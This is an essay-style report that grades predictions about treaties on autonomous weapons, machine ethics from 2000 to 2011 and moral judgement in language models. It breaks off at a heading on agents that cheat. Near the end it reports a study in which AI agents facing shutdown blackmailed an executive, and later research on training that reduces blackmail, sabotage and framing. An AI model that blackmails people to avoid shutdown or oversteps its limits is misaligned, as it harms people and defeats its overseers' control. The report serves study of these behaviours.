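The talks ended on November 21. Under the decision, the experts are to draft a whole document, not just elements of one, and recommend whether it should be binding. The decision doesn't include the word "negotiate", so the lowest threshold for a treaty, the opening of negotiations, is arguably still unmet. However, drafting a text that every government must accept is hard to distinguish from negotiating.

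Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules on a short timetable, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report. A diplomat who took part told Reuters that a protocol "at least" remained possible. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the result a "significant step forward", while ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Thöni's description is fair by the standards of the previous twelve years, but the decision does not settle the question on which the governments disagreed.

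### How one state can block a treaty

The CCW's members decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no state objects. A state can stop a treaty without openly opposing it by objecting to the agenda, the number of meeting days or a word in the mandate. The others must then change the proposal or drop it. At the 2026 conference the members couldn't adopt the agenda or the rules of procedure. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was enough, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. The 2028 recommendation also needs consensus, so any state that blocked a treaty in 2026 can do so again.

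A protocol binds only the states that join it, so Russia or the United States could let one pass and not join. But blocking the text lets them avoid the pressure that a treaty puts on states outside it. Their allies may sign it, and voters and arms companies may start to treat the weapon as disreputable.

The consensus rule doesn't always prevent agreement. In 1995 the CCW's members banned blinding laser weapons, before anyone had used them in war. That ban was easier to agree on than one on autonomous weapons because few armies thought they needed such lasers, and a laser made to blind people is easier to define than a degree of autonomy.

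Governments that wanted to ban landmines and cluster munitions gave up on the CCW and negotiated outside it. In October 1996, after CCW members had agreed only on weak limits for landmines, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa and sign a ban by the end of 1997. They agreed on a text in eleven months, and 122 states signed in December 1997. Norway began similar talks on cluster munitions in February 2007, and 107 states adopted a treaty in May 2008. Governments concluded each treaty about five years after the main campaign for it started. The campaign against autonomous weapons was more than 13 years old by December 2026.

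The drawback of the faster route is that the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Supporters can reply that the landmine ban nearly ended the international trade in antipersonnel mines and influenced countries that never signed. The ban weakened when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, fearing a Russian attack, withdrew in 2025 and 2026. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could probably be ready in a year or two if a government did what Canada and Norway had done, but much as Anderson and Waxman predicted, it would be widely accepted except by the countries with the most advanced weapons.

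Anderson and Waxman's preferred alternative has also made some progress. More than 50 states have endorsed a non-binding American declaration of 2023 on the military use of AI. Anderson and Waxman correctly identified which states would resist a ban and why, though it was easy to predict that a body with more than 100 members and a consensus rule would fail to agree. They also believed that a ban wouldn't work even if governments signed one, which nobody has been able to test.

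### The Metaculus question of 2018

On July 18, 2018, the Future of Life Institute (2018) published a pledge by AI companies and researchers. The signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support" developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons (quoted in Fortune, 2018). More than 160 companies and organisations had signed, including Google DeepMind. By early August, over 220 had signed (Kumar, 2018, *FLI July, 2018 Newsletter*).

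On the day of the announcement, Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, opened a question by Anthony (2018), *Of the top 10 AI companies, how many will pledge not to*, about how many of these companies would promise not to develop such weapons. (The author may be Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded both Metaculus and the institute behind the pledge.) When forecasting closed on August 15, 96 people had taken part and the community forecast was 6.23. Metaculus resolved the question on November 15 with the answer 2. It isn't clear which two companies counted, though Google is likely one of them because of DeepMind.

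The long list of signatories may have misled the forecasters. Small firms and university groups could sign without giving up much. But several of the largest companies sold computing services to armed forces, and a promise not to "support" the use of a weapon might have ruled out those sales. In October 2018 Microsoft reaffirmed that it would supply the American military, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon also defended such work. Both companies were competing for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion.

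How surprising was the answer? It depends on whether the companies made their decisions separately. Suppose, to keep the sum simple, that each had a 62.3 percent chance of pledging, which gives an average of 6.23. If the decisions were independent, the chance of two or fewer pledges would be

0.377¹⁰ + 10 × 0.623 × 0.377⁹ + 45 × 0.623² × 0.377⁸ ≈ 0.008

or about 1 in 120. At the other extreme, if either all ten pledged together or none did, the chance of two or fewer would be 37.7 percent. The companies watched each other and wanted many of the same contracts, so the right figure is somewhere in between. The miss could be a serious error or fairly ordinary bad luck.

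The forecast also counts as one miss rather than 96, because the forecasters answered the same question with much the same information. It does show that having many forecasters doesn't protect against a shared mistake. Here they probably mistook researchers' enthusiasm for commitment by their employers. But one miss can't show that forecasters generally expect too much restraint. On another question, 15 forecasters gave a 17 percent chance that the main professional society for AI would take a position on killer robots, and it didn't, according to Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*. Metaculus users have also given only a 5 percent chance that the United States will sign a treaty against autonomous weapons before 2031.

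### What became of the companies' commitments

On June 7, 2018, a month before the pledge, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles. He was responding to protests by thousands of employees against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, though it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training and search and rescue. The promise was broader than one about autonomous weapons alone, because it also covered weapons that people control.

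On February 4, 2025, Google removed its list of AI uses it would not pursue. The new principles promise human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, a standard that would allow some work on weapons. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another Google executive, said that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Hassabis had personally signed the 2018 pledge, which had no expiry date and no means of enforcement.

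The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 tested a narrower commitment. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On February 26, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that current AI was not reliable enough to run such weapons. He thought they might be essential to national defence, and had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

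OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately. Under the terms it published, its systems would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy required human control. This limit is narrower than it seems, because Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack. With no treaty in force, "any lawful purpose" can include autonomous weapons. A company that wants a stricter limit has to write it into its contracts, and the government can choose another supplier.

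### Score cards

Guterres's deadline formally runs to the end of December 2026, but the experts don't meet again until March 2027, so it can't be met. The Metaculus forecast is graded "wrong in kind" because the largest companies moved towards military work after 2018, and a later deadline would not have made it correct. The forecast's horizon was only four months, so its timing ratio would be meaningless.

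| Speaker and date | Kind | Deadline | Threshold | Outcome by December 2026 | Grade | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2013: a pre-emptive ban | Demand | None | Treaty in force | No agreed text | Cannot be scored | None |
| Anderson and Waxman, 2012: a ban would have little effect on the states that matter most | Forecast | None | None given | United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules | Cannot be scored; right so far about who would resist | None |
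| Guterres, 2023: a binding treaty | Target | By 2026 | Agreed text | Drafting to continue until 2028 | Date too early | At least 1.0 |
| Seven states, 2026: a draft protocol | Target | 2027 | Draft submitted | Conference chose a 2028 report instead | Open | None yet |
| Metaculus, 2018: about six of the top ten AI companies pledge | Forecast | November 2018 | Public pledge | Two | Wrong in kind | None |
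| Metaculus users, by 2025: 5 percent chance that the United States signs a treaty | Forecast | Before 2031 | Signature | No treaty to sign | Open | None yet |
| Google, 2018: no AI for weapons | Commitment | None | Policy kept | Dropped in February 2025 | Cannot be scored; lasted under seven years | None |

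## Programmed ethics: what researchers expected from 2000 to 2011

While campaigners tried to keep machines away from life-and-death decisions, a small group of philosophers and computer scientists worked on machine ethics, a term the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall introduced in 2000. They wrote at length about why people would need ethical machines. They seldom predicted when such machines would exist, and their best-known prediction with a rough deadline was of a disaster.

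### Four kinds of ethical agent

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, gave the field its vocabulary in 2006. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, explains the four kinds of machine he had in mind:

- An ethical impact agent does good or harm, whatever its makers intended. Robot camel jockeys in Qatar qualify because they reduce the demand for enslaved boys to ride the camels.
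- An implicit ethical agent has safety or honesty built into its design. Examples are a cash machine that pays out the right amount and a cockpit alarm that warns pilots when the ground is near.
- An explicit ethical agent applies general principles to the facts of different situations and can resolve conflicts between them.
- A full ethical agent can judge a wide variety of situations and also has consciousness, intentions and free will, as adult humans do.

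Moor wanted researchers to aim for explicit agents, because full agents might never exist and implicit ones were already common. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, gave two more reasons. A machine that follows a principle can cite it to justify a decision, and can apply it to situations its programmers didn't foresee. Researchers still use the four types. Czyszczoń (2025), for example, considered whether they fit the European Union's AI Act.

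Moor admitted that the difference between implicit and explicit agents can be a matter of degree. In 2007 he called explicit ethical robots "futuristic". The same year, Anderson and Anderson wrote that their own program for reminding patients to take medicine "minimally" met his definition. Both statements are defensible, since Moor was thinking of a robot that could handle many situations and the Andersons' program handled one.

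### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs

Wendell Wallach, a bioethicist at Yale, and the philosopher Colin Allen wrote the first book to survey the field, *Moral Machines* (2009). They classified designs by where the machine gets its ethics.

In a top-down design, engineers start with an ethical theory and work out what a computer needs in order to follow it. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics are top-down, and so is a program that adds up pleasure and pain. Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues hoped to write a robot's duties in formal logic, so that engineers could prove the robot would take only permitted actions. But simple rules can have strange consequences. Moor pointed out that Asimov's first law forbids a robot to let any human come to harm, so a household robot might have to leave home to protect strangers.

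In a bottom-up design, the machine gets its standards from examples, experience or simulated evolution. Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network on cases of killing and letting die, and it gave plausible answers to new cases but couldn't explain them. Bruce McLaren's program for engineering ethics retrieved relevant past cases, but did worse at this than an ethics review board. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki proposed in 2005 to search the web for what people consider acceptable, because they thought it safer for a machine to imitate millions of people than a few ethicists. Of these approaches, theirs now looks closest to the language models that later answered moral questions. Wallach (2007) warned that it was hard to evolve any complex agent inside a computer.

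Wallach and Allen expected both approaches to fail on their own and recommended a hybrid, according to Beavers's 2009 review of their book *Moral Machines*. Their model for the hybrid was virtue ethics, in which a person forms good habits through experience but can also reflect on them. In his 2007 talk, Wallach said that machines in constrained settings could manage without full moral reasoning "in the short run", but that hybrids would "eventually" be necessary.

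### The Andersons' method

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, did some of the most detailed practical work. With Chris Armen, they first wrote a utilitarian program called JEREMY, after Jeremy Bentham. For each person an action affects, the user estimates the pleasure on a scale from −2 to 2 and its likelihood as 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The program multiplies the two and adds up the results. An action that is very likely to delight one person, and has a middling chance of slightly annoying two others, scores

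2 × 0.8 + 2 × (−1 × 0.5) = 0.6

The theory was easy to program, but a sum like this can justify killing one person to save five. The Andersons preferred the theory of W. D. Ross, a Scottish philosopher who held in 1930 that people have several duties, each of which can give way to a stronger one. Ross left people to rely on intuition when duties conflict. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) tried to replace this intuition with a rule that a computer learned from experts' verdicts.

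Their program, MedEthEx, dealt with a single dilemma. A competent adult refuses a treatment, and the health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are preventing harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. Each action gets a score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction.

Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-held religious beliefs. Accepting his decision scores −2 for harm, −2 for benefit and +2 for autonomy, since the decision is fully his own. Trying again scores +2, +2 and −1. The experts' verdict is to accept. The program subtracts the scores of the wrong action from those of the right one, which gives −4, −4 and 3. It learned from this case and three others:

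| Treatment refused | Reason | Right action | Differences (harm, benefit, autonomy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic | Religious beliefs | Accept | −4, −4, 3 |
| Medicine that eases the symptoms of a virus | False rumours that it is unsafe | Accept | 0, −2, 2 |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life | Belief that he has no cancer | Try again | 2, 2, −2 |
| Simple surgery to remove a large facial growth | Resignation, probably due to depression | Try again | 0, 4, −2 |

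The learning technique was inductive logic programming, which finds logical rules that fit a set of examples. Each case provided one example of an action that is preferable to another and, with the two actions swapped, one example of an action that is not. The program began with the most general rule possible, that any action is preferable to any other. It then tightened the rule until it fitted all eight examples. In the result, an action is preferable if its differences reach all three minimums in any row of this table:

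| Harm | Benefit | Autonomy | Meaning for the health worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4 | 3 | Accept any fully autonomous refusal |
| −1 | −3 | −1 | Accept a less autonomous refusal if it does no harm and loses little benefit |
| 1 | −4 | −2 | Try again if a less autonomous refusal would do any harm |
| −4 | 3 | −2 | Try again if a less autonomous refusal would lose a large benefit |

(A minimum of −4 is no restriction, because no difference can be lower.)

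Now suppose the patient with the infection refuses the antibiotic because of a false rumour. He will still probably die without it, but accepting his decision now scores only +1 for autonomy. The differences in favour of trying again are 4, 4 and −2, which satisfy both of the "try again" rows. The differences in favour of accepting are −4, −4 and 2, which satisfy no row. The one-point change in autonomy has therefore reversed the answer, and the health worker should try again.

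The dilemma has three possible levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy, so there are only 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 cases, and all of them can be checked. The rule favours accepting the refusal in all nine cases where the refusal is fully autonomous and in two of the others, and trying again in the remaining seven.

The Andersons reported that the rule gave the correct answer in the 14 cases not used in training, and that as far as they knew, nobody had stated it before. But the correct answers, like the training verdicts, came from a book by two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from the team's own ethicist. The test therefore showed only that the program's answers matched these ethicists' judgments, and other ethicists might disagree with them. The rule also depended heavily on the choice of training cases. Without the case of the patient with the facial growth, the program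 would probably have learned to accept his refusal too.

But anyone can read the rule and dispute it, which is impossible with the weights of a neural network. The program also learned the rule from only four cases. The survey *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) still counted needing few examples as an advantage of the technique.

### The Nao robot

In 2010 the Andersons put a learned principle into Nao, a toddler-sized humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran. *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010), an article for Scientific American, describes how it worked. A doctor entered the time of a dose, the greatest harm that could result from missing it, how long that harm would take to develop, and the same details for the lost benefit. Nao could find the patient, bring the medicine and talk to him. The scores for harm and benefit changed over time, and Nao applied the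 principle to them to decide when to issue a reminder. It emailed the doctor if the patient was at risk of harm or of losing a considerable benefit.

The Andersons believed this was the first robot to base its actions on an ethical principle, but they said it could choose among only a few options. Under the grading thresholds, Nao counts as a demonstration. Their other example, a robot that settles an argument over a television remote by remembering who chose the programme the day before, was still theoretical.

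The principle had also changed by the time it was used in the robot. The 2006 rule lets a health worker challenge a patient's refusal only if the refusal is less than fully autonomous. In the 2010 article, the robot should challenge a refusal whenever not doing so would fail to prevent harm or would severely neglect the patient's welfare. The doctor entered nothing about the patient's reasons, so Nao couldn't have applied the 2006 condition anyway. If a patient refused an antibiotic on religious grounds, the robot would apparently report him by emailing the doctor. In 2007 the Andersons had treated such an email as equivalent to trying again to change the patient's mind, though it may be a mild intrusion.

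### Why the method did not scale

The computer learned only how to weigh the duties against each other. People had to supply the list of duties, the possible actions, the scores and the experts' verdicts, and in Nao's case the medical facts. Much of the ethical judgment goes into the scoring. Once someone has decided that a man refuses surgery because he is depressed and that the surgery would transform his life, the computer only has to subtract scores. The Andersons regarded gathering such information as a separate problem for AI research. Moor thought that computers' lack of common sense was probably the most serious objection to ethical robots.

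More duties mean many more possible conflicts. With three duties, each difference can take nine values, which makes 9³ = 729 combinations, although only 18 occur in the treatment dilemma. By 2017 the Andersons' design for an elder-care robot had seven duties, including keeping its battery charged, and six possible actions, as their slides for Internet2 (2017) show. On the original scale, seven duties would make

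9⁷ = 4,782,969

combinations. This overstates the difficulty, because most combinations never occur and one rule can cover many of those that do. But each new duty requires experts to agree about more conflicts, and each new job requires a new list of duties. Seven years after Nao, the Andersons were still working on elder care.

Agreement among experts was limited too. The Andersons started with medicine partly because ethicists agree more there than in other fields. They thought machines should not make decisions on their own where ethicists disagree. This precaution is sensible, but it excludes many decisions people might want help with.

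Later researchers kept the technique but faced the same limit. *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (2019), which describes an ethical chatbot, argues that experts can't write rules for every situation, so its program learns the detailed rules from cases. Wallach was harsher in Carnegie Council's *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines*, an interview with Allen, saying that nobody had seriously tried to build a machine that could make moral judgements until Delphi, a 2021 program based on a language model. That is unfair to the Andersons, who had built one, though only for a very narrow purpose.

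### What the founders said about dates

Most predictions about what machines would be able to do had no date. Anderson and colleagues planned to build ethical advisers first and machines that act for themselves later, but set no deadline for either. In *Ethics for Machines*, Hall argued that if people can build machines that are morally better than themselves, they have a duty to do so, which is a moral claim rather than a prediction. UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot* (2010) reports that the Andersons imagined computers learning ethics through dialogue with ethicists, but gives no date.

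The sceptical predictions were a little more definite. Moor thought the chance that robots "in the near future" could make competent ethical decisions in a wide range of situations was "undoubtedly small". He thought robots might do well enough in narrow jobs, such as distributing aid after a hurricane, but that full ethical agents were unlikely in the foreseeable future, if ever. In the National Humanities Center's *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), Allen wrote that machines capable of following moral principles still seemed remote. The Andersons had announced a robot that followed one a year earlier, so he must have had a much higher threshold in mind.

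The *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006) covers the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots, and sets no schedule for building ethical machines. The European Robotics Research Network produced it under the roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio after a meeting in Genoa. Veruggio looked about a decade ahead and set aside robot consciousness, free will and emotions as premature. Read as a forecast that none of these would appear by 2016, the roadmap was right, though few roboticists would have predicted otherwise. In *Model behaviour*, Veruggio was equally cautious about an ethical charter for robots that South Korea was drafting, because the field was still "identifying the real questions".

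Researchers were much bolder about the need for machine ethics. Wallach wrote in Philosophy Now's *The Conscience Of The Machine* that service robots would "soon" be caring for the elderly, and that safety would require computers and robots to become moral reasoners. Anderson and Anderson expected robots to become commonplace in assisted-living homes "soon". In 2007 they had cited a South Korean government plan to put "a robot in every home by 2010", the only exact date in this group.

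Supporters of machine ethics argued that robots would soon be everywhere, that designers couldn't foresee every situation, and that robots would therefore need ethical principles. Many robots did arrive, but most work without explicit ethics. The makers of robot vacuum cleaners and driverless taxis rely on sensors, speed limits and restrictions on where the machines may go, which are implicit ethics in Moor's sense. Supporters can reply that vacuuming is easier than caring for a frail person, and that robots have made slow progress in care homes partly because people don't trust their judgement. But care robots also have trouble lifting, walking and grasping, and better ethical principles won't solve those problems.

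### The predicted catastrophe

Wallach and Allen's best-known prediction appears on page 4 of *Moral Machines*. Beavers quotes them as predicting "a catastrophic incident" that a computer system would cause by "making a decision independent of human oversight". He gives the deadline as "within the next few years", but outside his quotation marks, so the wording may be his paraphrase. If it means three to five years, the deadline passed between 2012 and 2014. *6 Ways to Build Robots that Will Not Harm Humans*, published on Wallach and Allen's blog in October 2008, similarly warns that a "human disaster" is "just a matter of time", but gives no deadline.

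Three incidents are plausible candidates, and each fits part of the description.

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell almost 1,000 points, much of it within minutes, and regained about 600 within 20 minutes. A fund had started a program to sell $4.1 billion of stock-index futures without regard to price. Gizmodo's *How Much Longer Before Our First AI Catastrophe* reports that American regulators found other firms' trading algorithms had worsened the fall by selling aggressively and then withdrawing from the market. Nobody approved the individual trades, so the algorithms' decisions were independent in the ordinary sense. But nobody died, and most of the paper losses were reversed the same day.

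On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes. Technicians had failed to update one of the firm's eight servers, and obsolete code on that server sent millions of unwanted orders. The loss nearly destroyed the company but did little lasting damage to anyone else. Staff were watching and tried to intervene, but one of their attempts made the problem worse.

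The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. The crew of the first aircraft could not oversee this software because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual and they had no reason to know it existed. A strict reader could still deny that it acted without human oversight, since the pilots tried to counter its commands and had a switch that could cut it off.

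| Incident | Catastrophic? | Independent of human oversight? | Timing ratio if it counts | Grade if it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | Only briefly, for markets | Yes | 0.2–0.3 | Met |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | For one company | Partly; staff could not stop it in time | 0.6–1.0 | Met |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 | Yes | Largely; the first crew did not know about the software | 1.8–3.0 | Date too early |

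The airliners are the best match. In Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach named financial networks, along with power grids and weapons, as likely sources of harm, so a market crash could have fulfilled the prediction if it had ruined enough people, but neither of these two did. The word "decision" also has to exclude simple software faults. Otherwise the prediction had come true long before Wallach and Allen made it, when, between 1985 and 1987, faulty software in the Therac-25 radiation machine gave six patients massive overdoses, several of them fatal. The 737 MAX software only just passes this test, because it chose when to move the tail but did so by a fixed formula.

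If the prediction requires an incident in which no person could have intervened, none of the three qualifies. The prediction is then still unfulfilled after 17 years, with a ratio of at least 3.4 to 5.7.

Wallach and Allen used the prediction to argue for teaching machines ethics, but a program that could weigh duties would not have prevented any of these incidents. The 737 MAX software needed correct data on the angle of the nose, and Boeing changed it to compare two sensors and limited how often it could act. Stock exchanges introduced automatic trading pauses for shares whose prices move too fast. Both changes are again implicit ethics, which Moor considered too modest a goal.

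### Score cards

The ratio for the South Korean plan is counted from 2006, when the press reported the plan. Robot vacuum cleaners have since become common in South Korea, but not universal.

| Speaker and date | Kind | Deadline | Threshold | Outcome by December 2026 | Grade | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, 2000: a duty to build morally better machines | Ethical claim | None | None given | Not applicable | Cannot be scored | None |
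| South Korea, 2006: a robot in every home | Target | By 2010 | Routine use, South Korea | Not reached | Date too early | At least 5.0 |
| Veruggio, 2006: robot consciousness and free will premature | Forecast, implied | Not before 2016 | Demonstrated | No accepted demonstration | Met | At least 2.0 |
| Moor, 2007: widely competent ethical robots unlikely | Forecast | "Near future" | Demonstrated | None in the following ten years | Cannot be scored; right if ten years is the near future | None |
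| Wallach and Allen, 2009: a catastrophe from an independent computer decision | Warning | "Next few years", in Beavers's words | First incident | 737 MAX crashes from 2018 | Date too early; met if a financial crash counts | 1.8–3.0; 0.2–1.0 if a financial crash counts |
| Wallach, 2009: safety will require moral reasoners | Prediction of need | None | None given | Most robots rely on built-in limits | Cannot be scored | None |
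| Anderson and Anderson, 2010: robots commonplace in assisted living | Forecast | "Soon" | Routine use | In use in some homes, not commonplace | Cannot be scored | None |
| Allen, 2011: machines that follow moral principles remote | Forecast | None | None given | Depends on what counts as following a principle | Cannot be scored | None |

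## Moral judgement in language models: how those expectations turned out

The founders of machine ethics expected to build moral judgement deliberately, one duty or one job at a time. Instead, it came mostly from language models, which are programs that learn to predict text. By the mid-2020s, such a program could discuss a patient's refusal of an antibiotic or a friend's affair, although nobody had given it a list of duties and scores.

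Developers train these models in two main stages. First the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, including arguments about right and wrong in novels, court judgments and advice columns. Then people compare pairs of the model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Some companies add a written statement of principles, but the model doesn't derive its answers from a formal theory. In Wallach and Allen's terms the method is mostly bottom-up, and they had expected bottom-up designs to fail if used alone.

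### Delphi

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, was an early public test of this approach. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe taking a language model that could already answer common-sense questions and training it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, collected from crowd workers. A user typed in a situation and Delphi returned a short verdict, for example that killing a bear was wrong but killing a bear to save a child was OK.

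Delphi agreed with the crowd workers on 92.8 percent of situations it had not seen, compared with 60.2 percent for GPT-3, the best-known general language model of the time. These situations came from the same collection as the training data, and the public soon typed in stranger ones. Delphi condemned genocide, for example, but could approve of it if the user added that it would make everybody happy. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that Delphi was biased and inconsistent.

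A group of critics argued in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that the training method itself limited what Delphi could learn. Each training example pairs a situation s with a person's written judgement j. For N examples, training adjusts the model to make this sum as large as possible:

log p(j₁ | s₁) + log p(j₂ | s₂) + … + log p(j_N | s_N)

Here p(j | s) is the probability that the model gives to judgement j for situation s. If 70 percent of the crowd call an act rude and 30 percent call it fine, the sum is largest when the model gives "rude" a probability of 0.7, whether or not the act really is rude. Even a perfect model of this kind would therefore only reproduce the judgements of the people who supplied the data.

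The criticism is right, but Jiang and colleagues set out to describe people's moral opinions and did not claim to have found the correct ones. They saw Delphi as half of a method they took from the philosopher John Rawls, in which common opinions and general principles correct each other. This method is close to the hybrid Wallach and Allen had recommended.

They also concluded from GPT-3's low score that language models needed explicit teaching from "moral textbooks" like their own collection. That conclusion has held up less well. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, handled moral questions well after general training and human feedback. Human feedback includes plenty of moral teaching, so they were partly right, but the model didn't need a separate textbook.

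### Tests of moral judgement

In 2000 Allen and two colleagues proposed a test for moral machines, based on Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. In their comparative version, judges see what a machine and a person each did or said, and the machine passes if the judges don't rate it less moral than the person. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues ran a version of this test in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024). They asked GPT-4 and university students why certain acts were wrong, then showed pairs of answers to a representative sample of 299 American adults without revealing that a computer had written some of them. The adults rated GPT-4's answers higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. When the researchers revealed that one answer in each pair came from a computer, the adults identified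 it more often than chance, possibly because it was better written.

GPT-4 therefore passed Allen's comparative test 24 years after he proposed it. But the students were fairly weak competition, and the adults saw single answers and could not ask follow-up questions.

In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, with a stronger opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They took 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, his New York Times advice column, and asked 900 Americans to rate his advice and GPT-4o's. The participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Both experiments measure how persuasive ordinary readers find the answers, so a fluent answer that overlooks something important could still be rated higher. Appiah also has to entertain newspaper readers.

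Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) compared several language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models gave more altruistic answers than the people did. When a rule conflicted with the greater benefit, the models had a stronger preference for inaction. A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models, unlike the people, were also biased towards answering "no". Such a model might give inconsistent advice, opposing reporting a colleague when a user asks "Should I report him?" and opposing keeping quiet when the user asks "Should I keep quiet?". A third study, with 491 people, found the same biases in everyday dilemmas from the website Reddit.

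Cheung and colleagues then compared models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and concluded that this training was the likely source of the biases. The same training makes the models' advice polite and cautious, which may be part of why people like it. Developers have replaced these models several times since, so we can't infer from this result whether the models of late 2026 still change their advice in this way.

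*MoReBench* (2025) grades a model's reasoning as well as its verdict. Experts wrote more than 23,000 criteria for 1,000 moral scenarios. A criterion might require the model to notice that a third person would be affected, or to avoid recommending something harmful. Two models can reach opposite verdicts and both score well, which suits questions on which reasonable people disagree. The models did much better at avoiding harmful advice than at working logically through the considerations. Larger models weren't reliably better, and results in mathematics and programming did not predict the scores. However, the criteria reflect the experts' own views of good reasoning.

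The Andersons could check all 18 of their cases, but nobody can check every case a chatbot will face, so developers study samples of real use. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) reported a study of 300,000 conversations with Claude. Anthropic had earlier found more than 3,000 values in Claude's answers, and this study reduced them to four scales, including one that runs from warmth to rigour. Researchers can use the scales to measure how Claude's values vary between versions and languages, but not to decide how much variation is acceptable. A warmer answer in one language may be good manners, but different advice on the same dilemma would be harder to defend.

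### Teaching a model to give advice

All these tests examine what a model writes when someone asks it a moral question. But machine ethics was supposed to produce machines that act on ethical principles. Since about 2025, language models have increasingly worked as agents, programs that send email, edit files and run other software for their users.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas at work. In one, a model that handles a company's email learns that an executive is about to shut the model down and that he is having an affair. The researchers had deliberately left the models no harmless way to reach their goals, and Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reports that the models "consistently chose harm over failure". Some blackmailed the executive, although they recognised the moral problem. In one transcript, a model called its plan "an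 ethical gray area" that could be considered blackmail, then decided that its goal was more important.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to fix this. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, several kinds of extra training and measured its average rate of misbehaviour across three fictional dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. They measured the amount of training in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

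| Extra training | Amount | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

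In the second and third rows, the AI in the examples always behaves well. The main difference is that in the third row it explains why, and the misbehaviour rate is one-fifth as high. The last row is more surprising because in its examples a user has the dilemma and the AI only talks, yet the training changed what the model did when it had a dilemma of its own and tools to act with. This method used about one twenty-eighth as much text as the one in the row above, and the resulting model also did better on a broader set of safety tests.

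The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Before the training, Claude revised each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no extra training.

These results partly support the early programme. The Andersons had wanted to start with ethical advisers, and here practice at giving advice made a machine act better. Like the Andersons, Kutasov and colleagues value principles. They think teaching principles can work better than showing examples alone, and that doing both works best.

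But the experiments also show that a model's conduct can depend only loosely on its principles. In a variant of one dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, although a name has no bearing on ethical duties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail after training on dilemmas much like the test, but in less familiar situations it misbehaved far more often than its successor, Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 scored zero on the fictional dilemmas, but Kutasov and colleagues warn that this doesn't rule out harmful actions in untested situations.

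### Agents that cheat

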